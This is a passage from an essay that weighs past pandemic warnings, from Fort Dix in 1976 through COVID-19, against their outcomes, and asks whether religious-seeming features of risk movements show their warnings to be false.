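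The most prophetic phrase in pandemic preparedness was "not if, but when". Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, used it in Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*, a profile from about 2006. The claim has no date, so a year without a pandemic can't refute it. It is also almost certainly true. According to the profile, there were ten flu pandemics in the previous 300 years, or about a 1 in 30 chance each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 29 per cent over ten years and 82 per cent over fifty. A hospital deciding whether to buy ventilators needs the ten-year figure and some idea of how bad the pandemic would be.

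Caduff doesn't seem to have meant "prophecy" as an accusation. *Review of The Pandemic Perhaps* notes that the book doesn't look for culprits or try to explain why the prophecies failed. Still, the publisher's summary calls the pandemic "a catastrophe that never occurred" and describes it as paradoxical that the absence of disease made preparedness permanent. This isn't much of a paradox, since a town also keeps its fire station open after a year without fires.

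The same reviewer complained that Caduff treated the 2009 swine flu as a flop and didn't mention how badly it had hurt ethnic minorities. This is a serious omission, because a study of how experts talk about a disease can easily overlook who catches it. The reviewer also thought the book should have discussed causes such as urbanisation and environmental destruction much earlier, instead of mentioning them only briefly at the end. Nguyen was more sympathetic to Caduff and more critical of the experts, and thought the 2014 Ebola epidemic showed that all the preparation had achieved nothing.

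In Allegra Laboratory's *On Pandemic Prophecy, Unsustainable Lockdowns and the Magic of Numbers*, the interviewer said that the experts in Caduff's book used apocalyptic images but offered no vision of a better world afterwards. If so, pandemic warnings don't fit Norman Cohn's definition of millenarian belief and are closer to what Günther Anders called a naked apocalypse.

### Swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976

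In early 1976 a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It spread from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), then directed by David Sencer, proposed vaccinating the whole country. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe these events in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*.

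Many experts thought a pandemic was due. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had written that February that pandemics came every 11 years. But the gaps between the main flu pandemics since 1889 have been 29, 39, 11 and 41 years, so they follow no reliable cycle.

An official memo argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus appeared somewhere else. The others feared that the disease would then spread faster than people could be vaccinated. President Ford announced the programme beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had invented the two polio vaccines, and clinics vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks.

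The pandemic didn't come, and doctors began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. According to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination*, about 4 per cent of patients die within a year and 10 to 20 per cent are permanently disabled. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess in 1976 at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That makes about 450 cases, with roughly 18 deaths and 45 to 90 permanent disabilities at the usual rates. The government stopped the programme on 16 December.

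The next health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to investigate. They found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody had asked them for a number. Politicians heard that a pandemic was possible and thought of 1918. Sencer and Millar say the CDC had deliberately played down that comparison, but an official in the health department raised it in a memo to the White House. So the people giving the warning also argued from resemblance, in this case between two viruses.

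Making the vaccine was sensible at those odds, but it was a mistake to start injecting it after months of searching had found no case outside the army base. Sencer and Millar accept that this decision is open to "serious question and debate", though they think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake.

### Bird flu, 2005

The next big alarm was about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed nearly 70 people in Asia since 2003, almost all of them infected by birds. On 29 September 2005 the United Nations appointed a British doctor, David Nabarro, to coordinate its response. He said that day, "I am almost certain there will be another pandemic soon" (CIDRAP News, 2005). He also thought it very likely that H5N1 would soon spread easily between people. In ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* he says he isn't at liberty to predict numbers, then says deaths "could be anything from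 5 to 150 million".

The World Health Organization quickly gave a range of 2 to 7.4 million instead. Its spokesman, quoted in RFE/RL's *World* (2005), admitted that "all of this is guess work". According to Fox News, scientists' predictions ran from fewer than 2 million to 360 million.

Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about how many people would fall ill and how many of the sick would die. The world had about 6.5 billion people. If a quarter of them fell ill and 1 per cent of the sick died, the toll would be about 16 million. If half fell ill and 5 per cent of the sick died, it would be about 160 million. The WHO based its lower range on the fairly mild pandemic of 1957. The pandemic virus didn't exist yet, so nobody could measure how deadly it would be.

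Nabarro was right that a pandemic would come soon, since one began in 2009. But a different virus caused it, and it killed far fewer people than even the WHO's lowest figure. H5N1 still doesn't spread easily between people, and was known to have killed fewer than 500 by the end of 2025. The Irish Times' *Flu pandemic is a question of 'when' not 'if'* noted at the time that the UN and the WHO disagreed about the death toll but agreed that a pandemic was a question of "when", which was the prediction least likely to be wrong.

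The sceptical science journalist Wendy Orent called Osterholm the most strident of the "doomsayers" in an article titled "Chicken Little", but she also had an argument, based on a theory from the biologist Paul Ewald. Flu usually spreads through people well enough to walk around, so very deadly strains tend to die out. Ewald thought 1918 was an exception because soldiers packed into trenches and hospitals could pass the virus on even when they couldn't move. He expected no repeat without those conditions.

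Osterholm called Ewald's argument "plain BS" and replied that many people in poor countries live in nearly trench-like crowding. Ewald's forecast has held so far for flu. But his theory doesn't account for viruses that spread mainly before people feel very ill, as Covid-19 did in 2020. Killing people two weeks later does little to reduce the spread of such a virus.

Osterholm's record before 2005 was mixed. In the 1980s he predicted that there would be no AIDS vaccine in his lifetime, and there still isn't one. After the September 11 attacks he spoke of evidence that Iraq had secret stocks of smallpox, but nobody ever found any stocks.

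### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 scientists identified a new swine flu in Mexico and the United States, and on 11 June the WHO declared a pandemic. Early estimates of the share of patients who would die ranged from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent. A decade later the WHO put it at 0.02 per cent (Caduff 2020, *What Went Wrong*), one-fifth of the lowest early estimate.

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a "false pandemic" and accused drug companies of influencing the WHO so they could sell vaccines. The British MP Paul Flynn, who wrote the assembly's 2010 report, used milder language but agreed that the WHO and governments had exaggerated the danger and wasted a lot of public money. France, for example, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million.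 As with Y2K, these critics were alleging profiteering more than religious thinking.

Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, a count that seemed to support Flynn but missed most of the people who died, because they had never been tested, especially in Africa and South-East Asia. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated the true number by combining infection rates from 12 countries with death rates among the sick in five rich countries, then adjusting for the higher risk of dying from lung infections in poorer countries. They estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year, with a range of 152,000 to 575,000, or roughly 15 times the confirmed count.

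That death toll is also no higher than ordinary flu's in a typical year, so Flynn was right that the pandemic had been mild overall. But seasonal flu mainly kills old people, and about 80 per cent of those who died in this pandemic were under 65. Measured in years of life lost, the pandemic was considerably worse than a normal flu season.

The WHO asked an independent committee to examine its conduct, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had investigated the 1976 programme. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic, but it criticised the WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for having no consistent way to describe how severe a pandemic was. The WHO defined a pandemic by how far a virus had spread, but until May 2009 one of its web pages also mentioned "enormous numbers of deaths and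 illness", so anyone who had read that page had good reason to feel misled.

Fineberg's committee made its own forecast, that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency.

### What the experts got right and wrong about COVID-19

The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people had predicted something like it. The Spectator's *The danger of learning too much from Covid* notes that Bill Gates warned in 2015 of a pandemic. In 2018 Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at Edinburgh, described an animal virus from China that could spread around the world. These predictions deserve only a little credit, because a pandemic within a few decades was always likely.

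The warnings about shortages were more impressive because anyone could have checked them in advance. Osterholm told Congress and reporters around 2005 that hospitals kept no real stocks of masks and gloves, that three-quarters of intensive-care ventilators were in use on any given day, and that 80 per cent of American medicines depended on raw materials from abroad. In March 2020 a US health official said the country had about 1 per cent of the masks it would need in a severe pandemic. Osterholm had also compared a pandemic to a blizzard lasting 12 to 18 months, which if anything underestimated how long COVID-19 would last.

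Before COVID-19, experts mostly expected the wrong virus. Frédéric Keck, a French anthropologist, had studied the scientists who watch for bird flu in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. *Review of Avian Reservoirs* remarks that he and they were all confident that the next catastrophic pandemic would be influenza. It suggests that the effort might have been better spent on stockpiling ventilators, but also notes that all three places did well against COVID-19, perhaps because of their bird flu exercises.

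Some planners had considered coronaviruses. The WHO's 2018 list of priority diseases included SARS and MERS, which are both caused by coronaviruses, and an unknown "Disease X". An American exercise in October 2019 simulated a coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. But most national plans were for flu, and this had practical consequences. In 2019 the WHO advised against tracing and quarantining the contacts of flu patients, because flu spreads too quickly for this to help much. South Korea, which had learned from earlier coronavirus outbreaks, traced contacts from the start and had only about 240 deaths by the end of April 2020. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

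In October 2019 a team including researchers at Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for pandemics. Caduff told Allegra Laboratory that the ranking needed revision.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1 | 2,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2,200 |
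| South Korea | 9 | 110 |
| Germany | 14 | 1,300 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 10 |
| Greece | 37 | 2,000 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 330 |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because rich countries have more old people and count deaths more thoroughly. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), one of whom had helped create the index, adjusted for both and found that higher-ranked countries did tend to have fewer excess deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score suggested. The index measured laboratories, plans and hospitals, but not whether a government would use them.

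Health agencies were also slow to raise the alarm. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh, in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, describe how scientists waited in early 2020 for sufficient evidence that the virus spread between people. They quote an international panel that found the alert system biased "towards inaction". Wodarg and Flynn had made the opposite complaint ten years earlier.

### Forecasts from early 2020

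Several well-known sceptics published numbers in the first months of the pandemic:

- On 16 March Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, predicted about 500 American deaths. He later blamed an error and raised the figure to 5,000. The country passed that in early April.
- A day after Epstein, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis suggested that about 10,000 Americans might die, if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those died. The toll passed 10,000 within three weeks. He had offered this as one possibility, and mentioned a much worse one.
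- In May the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta said that the virus probably killed closer to 1 in 10,000 of the people it infected than 1 in 1,000. It had already killed more than 1 in 2,000 of everybody in Britain, infected or not.
- In July Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 deaths. More than 1.1 million Americans eventually died.

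Wodarg also returned in early 2020, arguing that nobody would have noticed the new virus without a test for it. In March, deaths in the Italian province of Bergamo were more than six times the usual number.

Caduff made a similar mistake in *What Went Wrong*. He reasonably argued that nobody could yet say how lethal the virus was, and that early estimates are usually too high, as in 2009. But he then cited estimates that the virus killed only 0.03 or 0.06 per cent of those infected. He seems to have misread the second, which was the share of a German town's whole population that had died. When his article appeared in July 2020, COVID-19 had already killed more than 0.2 per cent of New Yorkers, so both figures were far too low.

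In *Covid, Twitter, and Critique* (Caduff and Bonilla 2020), an interview from May 2020, Caduff asked why COVID-19 deserved so much more attention than tuberculosis, AIDS and malaria, which by his figures together killed about 2.5 million people a year. COVID-19 went on to cause about three times as many deaths a year in 2020 and 2021, despite the measures against it. His question about why the world tolerates the other deaths is still a good one.

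The best-known alarming forecast came from Imperial College London on 16 March. Caduff writes that the Imperial team "predicted" 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. But those figures were for an epidemic in which nobody took any precautions, a scenario the team called unlikely. We can't check the figures directly. But one of the team's main assumptions was that about 0.9 per cent of infected people in Britain would die, and a large antibody survey in England later that year gave almost exactly the same figure.

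Other modellers did much worse. In April Jasmine Gardner and colleagues forecast about 96,000 deaths in Sweden under its relatively relaxed policy. Fewer than 6,000 people died there in the first wave, mainly because Swedes changed their behaviour without waiting for orders. Some forecasters who weren't modellers did better by admitting how little they knew. On 25 March one of them, Liptay, gave an 80 per cent chance that between 3,000 and 50,000 Americans would have died by 13 April, with 12,000 as the best guess. UnHerd reports that 22,108 had died by then.

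### Agamben and the religion of medicine

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben gave the fullest version of the secular-religion charge during the pandemic. In "Medicine as Religion", published in May 2020, he argued that three great systems of belief had coexisted in the modern West: Christianity, capitalism and science. He thought science had now won, and that medicine was the part of it that people practise as a cult. The argument goes roughly like this:

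1. Medicine borrows its doctrine from biology but turns it into a struggle between an evil god, disease, and a good one, health.
2. People used to take part in the cult only now and then, when they saw a doctor or took a pill. In the pandemic it filled every hour of their lives.
3. Taking part used to be voluntary, but now the state compelled it.
4. The Greek word *krisis* meant both the moment when a doctor judged whether a patient would live and, for Christians, the Last Judgement. The new religion keeps the crisis going for ever and promises no salvation at the end.

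The third step is a real political objection, and a government that locks people in their homes should have to answer it. The objection would be just as strong if medicine had nothing in common with religion. The first step is much weaker, because people can try to avoid an infection without believing in an evil god. The fourth step turned out to be wrong about the crisis, since nearly every government had dropped its restrictions by 2023.

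Agamben had also got the facts wrong. On 26 February 2020 he wrote of the "invention of an epidemic", relying on a statement from Italy's National Research Council that most cases were mild. About a dozen people had died of Covid-19 in Italy by then. By the time he published the essay on religion, nearly 29,000 had died, but he did not explain his error in that essay.

Agamben's friend Jean-Luc Nancy, a French philosopher, replied to the February article within a day. Nancy recalled that almost thirty years earlier, doctors had told him he needed a heart transplant. Agamben was one of the very few people who advised him to ignore them, and Nancy thought he would have died soon if he had taken that advice. The case is a fair reminder that medical predictions are often correct, though one case can't settle whether doctors have too much power.

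Less scholarly versions of the charge soon followed. The playwright C. J. Hopkins wrote of a "Covidian cult" in October 2020, and opponents of restrictions mocked masks as religious clothing. Some people probably did wear masks outdoors to show which side they were on, but that is a separate question from whether masks filter the virus, which experiments have tested.

### Objections to lockdowns

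Caduff's better arguments against lockdowns don't depend on rejecting anything the experts said about the virus. He told Allegra Laboratory that national lockdowns had not been part of any preparedness plan and had existed only as an option in mathematical models. He also insisted that a virus "causes disease, not hunger and unemployment", and described what India's lockdown did to people who lived on daily wages and to cancer patients who couldn't reach a hospital.

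Preparedness experts had not spent years calling for lockdowns, which matters for the charge of prophecy. In January 2020 a WHO official called the Wuhan lockdown unprecedented and said the WHO had certainly not recommended it. Governments improvised, often after seeing pictures of overwhelmed Italian hospitals.

The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 objected to lockdowns too. Gupta wrote it with Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. They accepted that the virus was very dangerous to old people, and proposed protecting them while everyone else returned to normal life. Critics replied that nobody knew how to do this when so many old people live with younger ones or depend on them for care.

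The two kinds of objection are hard to separate completely, because the case for any restriction depends on how deadly the disease is. Closing schools would have been absurd if COVID-19 had killed 0.03 per cent of those it infected, but at nearly 1 per cent, the decision depends on how much good and harm each measure does. Both sides can cite Sweden as evidence. In 2020 it had several times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway or Finland, but its excess mortality for 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe.

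Caduff also thought it would be impossible to keep restrictions in place until a vaccine arrived. The Imperial team expected that to take 18 months or more, but Britain gave its first vaccinations on 8 December 2020, less than nine months after the team's report. Caduff and the Imperial team had both been too pessimistic, and the early vaccine made delaying infections much more worthwhile.

### Is the risk of a pandemic rising?

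After COVID-19, the WHO, the World Bank and the G20 called for much more spending on preparedness, about $31 billion a year in one estimate. They justified it partly by saying that pandemics were becoming more likely. REPPARE, a University of Leeds project led by Garrett Brown and David Bell, set out to check this claim. Bell is a public health doctor who used to work for the WHO.

In *Rational Policy over Panic* (2024), the REPPARE team reviewed the sources that these organisations had cited and argued that they mostly showed a rise in reported outbreaks, which better tests could explain. Laboratories today can sequence a new virus in a day, whereas a clinic in 1970 could not tell one from any other fever. The team also pointed out how few people the famous outbreaks before COVID-19 had killed. SARS killed about 800 and the West African Ebola epidemic about 11,300, while tuberculosis kills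 more than a million every year. Apart from the word "panic" in its title, the paper argues from evidence and does not rely on comparisons to prophets or cults.

Critics of REPPARE point out that the Brownstone Institute has helped to pay for it. Jeffrey Tucker, who helped to organise the Great Barrington Declaration, founded the institute in 2021, and it campaigns against pandemic restrictions. This is a good reason to check REPPARE's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Amanda Meadows and colleagues (2023), who published some of the best evidence that the danger is growing, also had a commercial interest, because they worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells disease monitoring.

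Meadows and colleagues studied a few dangerous viruses that pass from animals to people, including Ebola but not COVID-19. Between 1963 and 2019, the number of outbreaks grew by about 5 per cent a year and deaths by about 9 per cent. If that continued, these viruses would kill 12 times as many people in 2050 as in 2020. Better testing is a less convincing explanation for this growth, because people tend to notice an outbreak of Ebola. But about two-thirds of the 17,000 deaths in the data came from one epidemic in West Africa, so the trend in deaths depends heavily on that outbreak.

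REPPARE's argument about small death tolls has a more serious weakness. A few large pandemics cause nearly all pandemic deaths, so the danger will always look small in a period without one. Someone who averaged the deaths from new viruses between 2000 and 2019 would have concluded that there was little to worry about. REPPARE replies that COVID-19 may have escaped from a laboratory, in which case it is poor evidence about natural outbreaks. That may be so, but a pandemic that starts in a laboratory can be just as deadly, and would call for different precautions rather than fewer.

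The history of pandemics is too short to show whether they are becoming more frequent. There were three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, and there were two pandemics, including COVID-19, in the first quarter of this one. If the old rate still applied, the chance of at least two in 25 years would be about 17 per cent, so the recent run is slightly surprising but could easily be luck. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) used four centuries of epidemics to estimate that a person has about a 38 per cent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in their lifetime. They thought this might double in the coming decades, but the doubling depends on how quickly new diseases appear, which REPPARE disputes. The 38 per cent estimate doesn't depend on that, and it is already high enough to justify a stock of masks.

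The doubters now run much of the US government's health policy. Bhattacharya became head of the National Institutes of Health in 2025. That November he and a colleague argued that the old strategy of collecting viruses and designing vaccines in advance had failed, and that making people healthier would protect them better. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

H5N1, the virus Nabarro warned about in 2005, spread to American dairy cattle in 2024 and infected about 70 people over the next year, most of them farm workers. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled a contract with Moderna to develop a vaccine against it.

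## Whether religious features show that a warning is false

In the cases so far, critics who found a real mistake in a warning usually found it by looking at harvests, warheads or coal reserves, without relying on the comparison with religion. The comparison could still be evidence that a warning is false, even if those critics didn't need it. If a movement has prophets, sins and an approaching end, should that make us doubt its predictions, and by how much?

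### From resemblance to falsity

The resemblance between religious stories and warnings of catastrophe is often easy to see. *Introduction—A Common Structure*, an essay in the religion and science journal Zygon, summarizes the usual story: the world is coming to an end, evil people are the cause, and there is very little we can do, but we may be able to save ourselves by acting differently and changing the system. With small adjustments, this story fits both Noah's flood and the message of a climate march.

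Getting from there to a false warning takes two more steps:

1. Religious people keep their beliefs whatever the evidence shows, so members of a movement that resembles a religion probably do too.
2. If people keep a belief whatever the evidence shows, the belief is false.

In step 1, the critic infers from a movement's resemblance to a religion that its members reason badly, which is a claim about psychology. In step 2, the critic concludes that their warning is false. This is the genetic fallacy, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

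The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, who credits the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, illustrates the fallacy with the argument that smoking bans must be sinister because the Nazis restricted smoking. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and we would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed. Similarly, thermometers would show that the world is warming even if no campaigner had ever felt guilty about flying.

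### When the origin of a belief matters

Boudry doesn't think this reply always works. In *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he discusses the theory that people believe in gods because human minds are too quick to detect invisible agents. Some philosophers say the theory has no bearing on whether God exists. Boudry thinks the origin of the belief would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible direct evidence for God, but that it matters because we don't.

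Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning, finds the idea of a genetic fallacy strange. In *The Genetic Fallacy* he asks what could make a belief reliable if its causes don't. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, we can't evaluate all the positions it searched, but we trust the move because we understand how the program searches. Most people are in a similar situation when they hear a warning about soot in the stratosphere.

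This suggests a better version of the critics' argument. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is hardly any evidence for it. Suppose we give a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, and then learn that some people believe it. (The probabilities here and in the next few paragraphs are invented.) If they are glaciologists who would believe it 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 5 per cent of the time if it was false, the chance rises to 67 per cent. If they belong to a church whose members would believe it 95 per cent of the time either way, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

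The better argument removes a reason for believing the warning but gives no reason to disbelieve it. It also helps explain why Richard Muller's temperature record was so persuasive, since a sceptic was unlikely to report that much warming unless he had found it.

People also argue that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Klement describes such arguments in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, and "Thousands of scientists agree" is usually one of them. Klement notes that a critic can refute these arguments with more reasoning about the belief's origins. So someone who cites a consensus can't accuse a critic of the genetic fallacy for attributing that consensus to money or fashion. But the critic's explanation has to be the better one, and for global warming it would also have to explain why scientists at Exxon held the belief.

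### How much one feature should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (share of sound movements with the feature ÷ share of unsound movements with it)

A movement is "sound" here if the danger it warns of is real and roughly as large as it claims. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 movements are sound, and that 60 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the unsound ones talk about sin and doom. Then 60 sound movements and 720 unsound ones talk this way. If we know only that a movement is one of these 780, the chance that it is sound is about 7.7 per cent, down from 10 per cent, so we have learned very little.

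Now suppose that 10 per cent of the sound movements and 50 per cent of the unsound ones have moved a failed date without explaining why. That makes 10 sound movements and 450 unsound ones, so the chance that such a movement is sound drops to about 2.2 per cent.

How strongly a religious feature suggests that a warning is false depends on how much more common the feature is among false warnings than among sound ones. Showing that nearly all failed doomsday cults talked about sin is therefore not enough, because people with sound warnings probably often talk the same way. General Farrell, for example, wrote of doomsday after watching a successful atomic bomb test. Unexplained changes of date are probably much rarer among sound forecasters, because someone with a good model can usually work out which assumption failed. Researchers could trace the error in James Hansen's 1988 forecast to his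 assumptions about emissions, but Paul Ehrlich just moved his predicted famines into the 1980s.

A new movement hasn't been around long enough for a predicted date to pass without the catastrophe. A critic who wants to judge it early may have only the weaker kind of feature to go on, which might be one reason critics emphasize that kind so much.

Treating related parallels as independent evidence is also a mistake. Michael Crichton's speech drew five parallels between environmentalism and Christianity, from Eden to communion. If they were independent and each had the same ratio as talk of doom, together they would lower the chance from 10 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, almost as much as an unexplained change of date would. But a writer who grew up with the Bible and compares a forest to Eden is likely to use the rest of the story too, so the five parallels should count for little more than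 one.

Direct evidence easily outweighs a feature as weak as talk of doom. Suppose an outside team makes a measurement that is 50 times as likely if the warning is sound as if it is not. For the movement that talks of doom, the probability that the warning is sound rises from 7.7 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if it had not talked of doom. For the movement that moved its date, the probability reaches only 53 per cent. Even that may be too low, because a movement's bad habits matter mainly as a clue to evidence we haven't seen, and the measurement gives us some of that evidence.

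To replace these invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need a large collection of past warnings, including sound ones, and readers to score each movement's language without knowing how its warning turned out.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

The idea that religious people keep their beliefs whatever happens draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space sent her messages through automatic writing. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

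Festinger and his colleagues predicted that people who had invested heavily in such a belief, and had fellow believers around them, would keep it after it failed and try harder to convert others. They and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. The saucers didn't come. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had previously made little effort to recruit anyone began contacting newspapers themselves. A year after the book came out, Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with what they have seen or done, and try to reduce the discomfort.

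Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with other records, including a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and found a very different story:

- The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's messages had told her to spread the word since April. The book says that apparently none of the fifty or so people who received a letter from her follower Charles Laughead in August published it, but a magazine called Roundhouse printed it in September.
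- The researchers interpreted similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man selling cemetery plots, and they treated this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and they used this to illustrate how hard the group was recruiting.
- Riecken helped to bring about the new message. Members revered him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. He came back and declared that the doubts had gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the flood.
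- The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

Kelly makes a strong case about the recruiting and Riecken's interference, and either would ruin the study as a test of the theory. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group, so they would have found it hard not to influence it.

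Kelly goes too far in saying that Martin recanted. She had rushed her followers into the backyard to meet the saucers, so her later claim that she hadn't expected a physical rescue looks more like an excuse than an admission. Laughead similarly suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure. They seem to have dropped the prophecy and kept the outlook behind it, much as Ed Yourdon and Gary North did when they quietly removed old forecasts after the Year 2000 problem caused little disruption.

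The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones defended dissonance theory in *Cognitive dissonance and journalism* (March 2026). He pointed out that Festinger and his colleagues had set five conditions for a belief to grow stronger after a failed prediction, and never said that it always would or that the effect would last. He also cited the many other studies that support the theory, such as those in which people make difficult decisions or act against their values. Those studies may well vindicate the theory, but a critic of a risk movement needs to know what groups do after a failed prediction, and the evidence on that doesn't help the critic much.

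*When the Bombs Drop* (Balch and colleagues, 1983) describes an earlier study of a Christian sect that expected a nuclear attack. Its 135 believers went into fallout shelters, and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They didn't try to win converts afterwards. Balch and colleagues themselves studied a Baha'i group, which lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) reviews the published cases and concludes that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Surviving groups are easier to study, which is part of why other scholars had thought that such groups usually survive.

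People in doomsday groups often respond to a failed date by leaving. The movements that outlive several failed dates are those whose members found a way to explain the failures, so a critic who looks only at those movements will overestimate how stubborn believers are. This makes step 1 of the critics' argument weaker than its popularity suggests. The people in the fallout shelters were also hiding from weapons that existed. They got the date from a prophet, so its failure was not evidence about Soviet missiles.

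### Who people think will end the world

Critics of risk movements tend to treat the expectation of an approaching end as a single state of mind. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, split it into five parts. Their questionnaire asks:

- how soon the end will come
- whether human beings will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural power will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
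- whether it will be a good or a bad thing

They gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each person then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget.

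*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly a third of respondents thought the world would end in their lifetime. People who expected humans to cause the end rated the risks as more serious, while people who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe in conspiracies.

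The most distinctly religious part of the belief is that a god controls the ending, and on this evidence, people who believe this are less supportive of preventing it. Risk movements differ from these believers because they exist to demand prevention.

One result partly supports the critics. People who thought humans would end the world were more alarmed on average, even though each person read about a randomly chosen risk. This suggests a general outlook that makes many dangers look worse. Someone with that outlook might be alarmed by a particular danger whether or not it was real, so their alarm is weak evidence that it is.

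The study can't show that the beliefs cause the reactions, because only the choice of risk was random. People who thought the end would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme measures against those risks, such as martial law. Billet told DW that believing they have a personal role and that a utopia will follow helps people cope with threats that distress others. That might explain the tolerance, but not obviously the support for extreme measures.

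Some people who tell a survey that the end is near may not really believe it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 poll in which one person in seven worldwide said the end was near, and some expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they didn't expect to repay. The essay suggests that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown in the same way, but that climate scientists behave quite differently, particularly in how they gather evidence.

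Behaviour, interpreted carefully, is a reasonable test of whether someone believes a warning, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true. A man who says a flood is coming on Friday and buys a new carpet on Thursday probably doesn't believe in the flood. A woman who fears climate change and still flies may believe every word of the warning, since her staying at home would make almost no difference to the climate.

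### Hughes's four biases

The sociologist James Hughes looked at how millennial habits of thought distort people's judgement of dangers that may well be real. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Hughes accepts that the fear of a nuclear war that ends civilisation is "grounded in all-too-real possibility". He describes four biases to watch for:

- **Utopian optimism:** history is bound to end well.
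- **Apocalyptic pessimism:** history is bound to end in disaster.
- **Fatalism:** nothing people do can change the outcome.
- **Messianism:** one person, group or project has a unique part to play in saving the world.

Hughes doesn't think these attitudes are always mistaken. He considers the fear during the Cuban missile crisis entirely justified, and people really would be powerless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. He advises checking whether we are ignoring other analyses that would undermine our reaction.

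Hughes finds fatalism among Christians who expect everything to get worse until Christ returns and who think humans can't affect the timing. They believe all they can do is save as many souls as possible first. This fits the finding by Billet and colleagues about people who expect God to cause the end. But people can also be fatalistic without believing in a god. Ehrlich thought nothing could prevent the famines he predicted for the 1970s, and he wanted rich countries to stop sending food to places he judged beyond hope.

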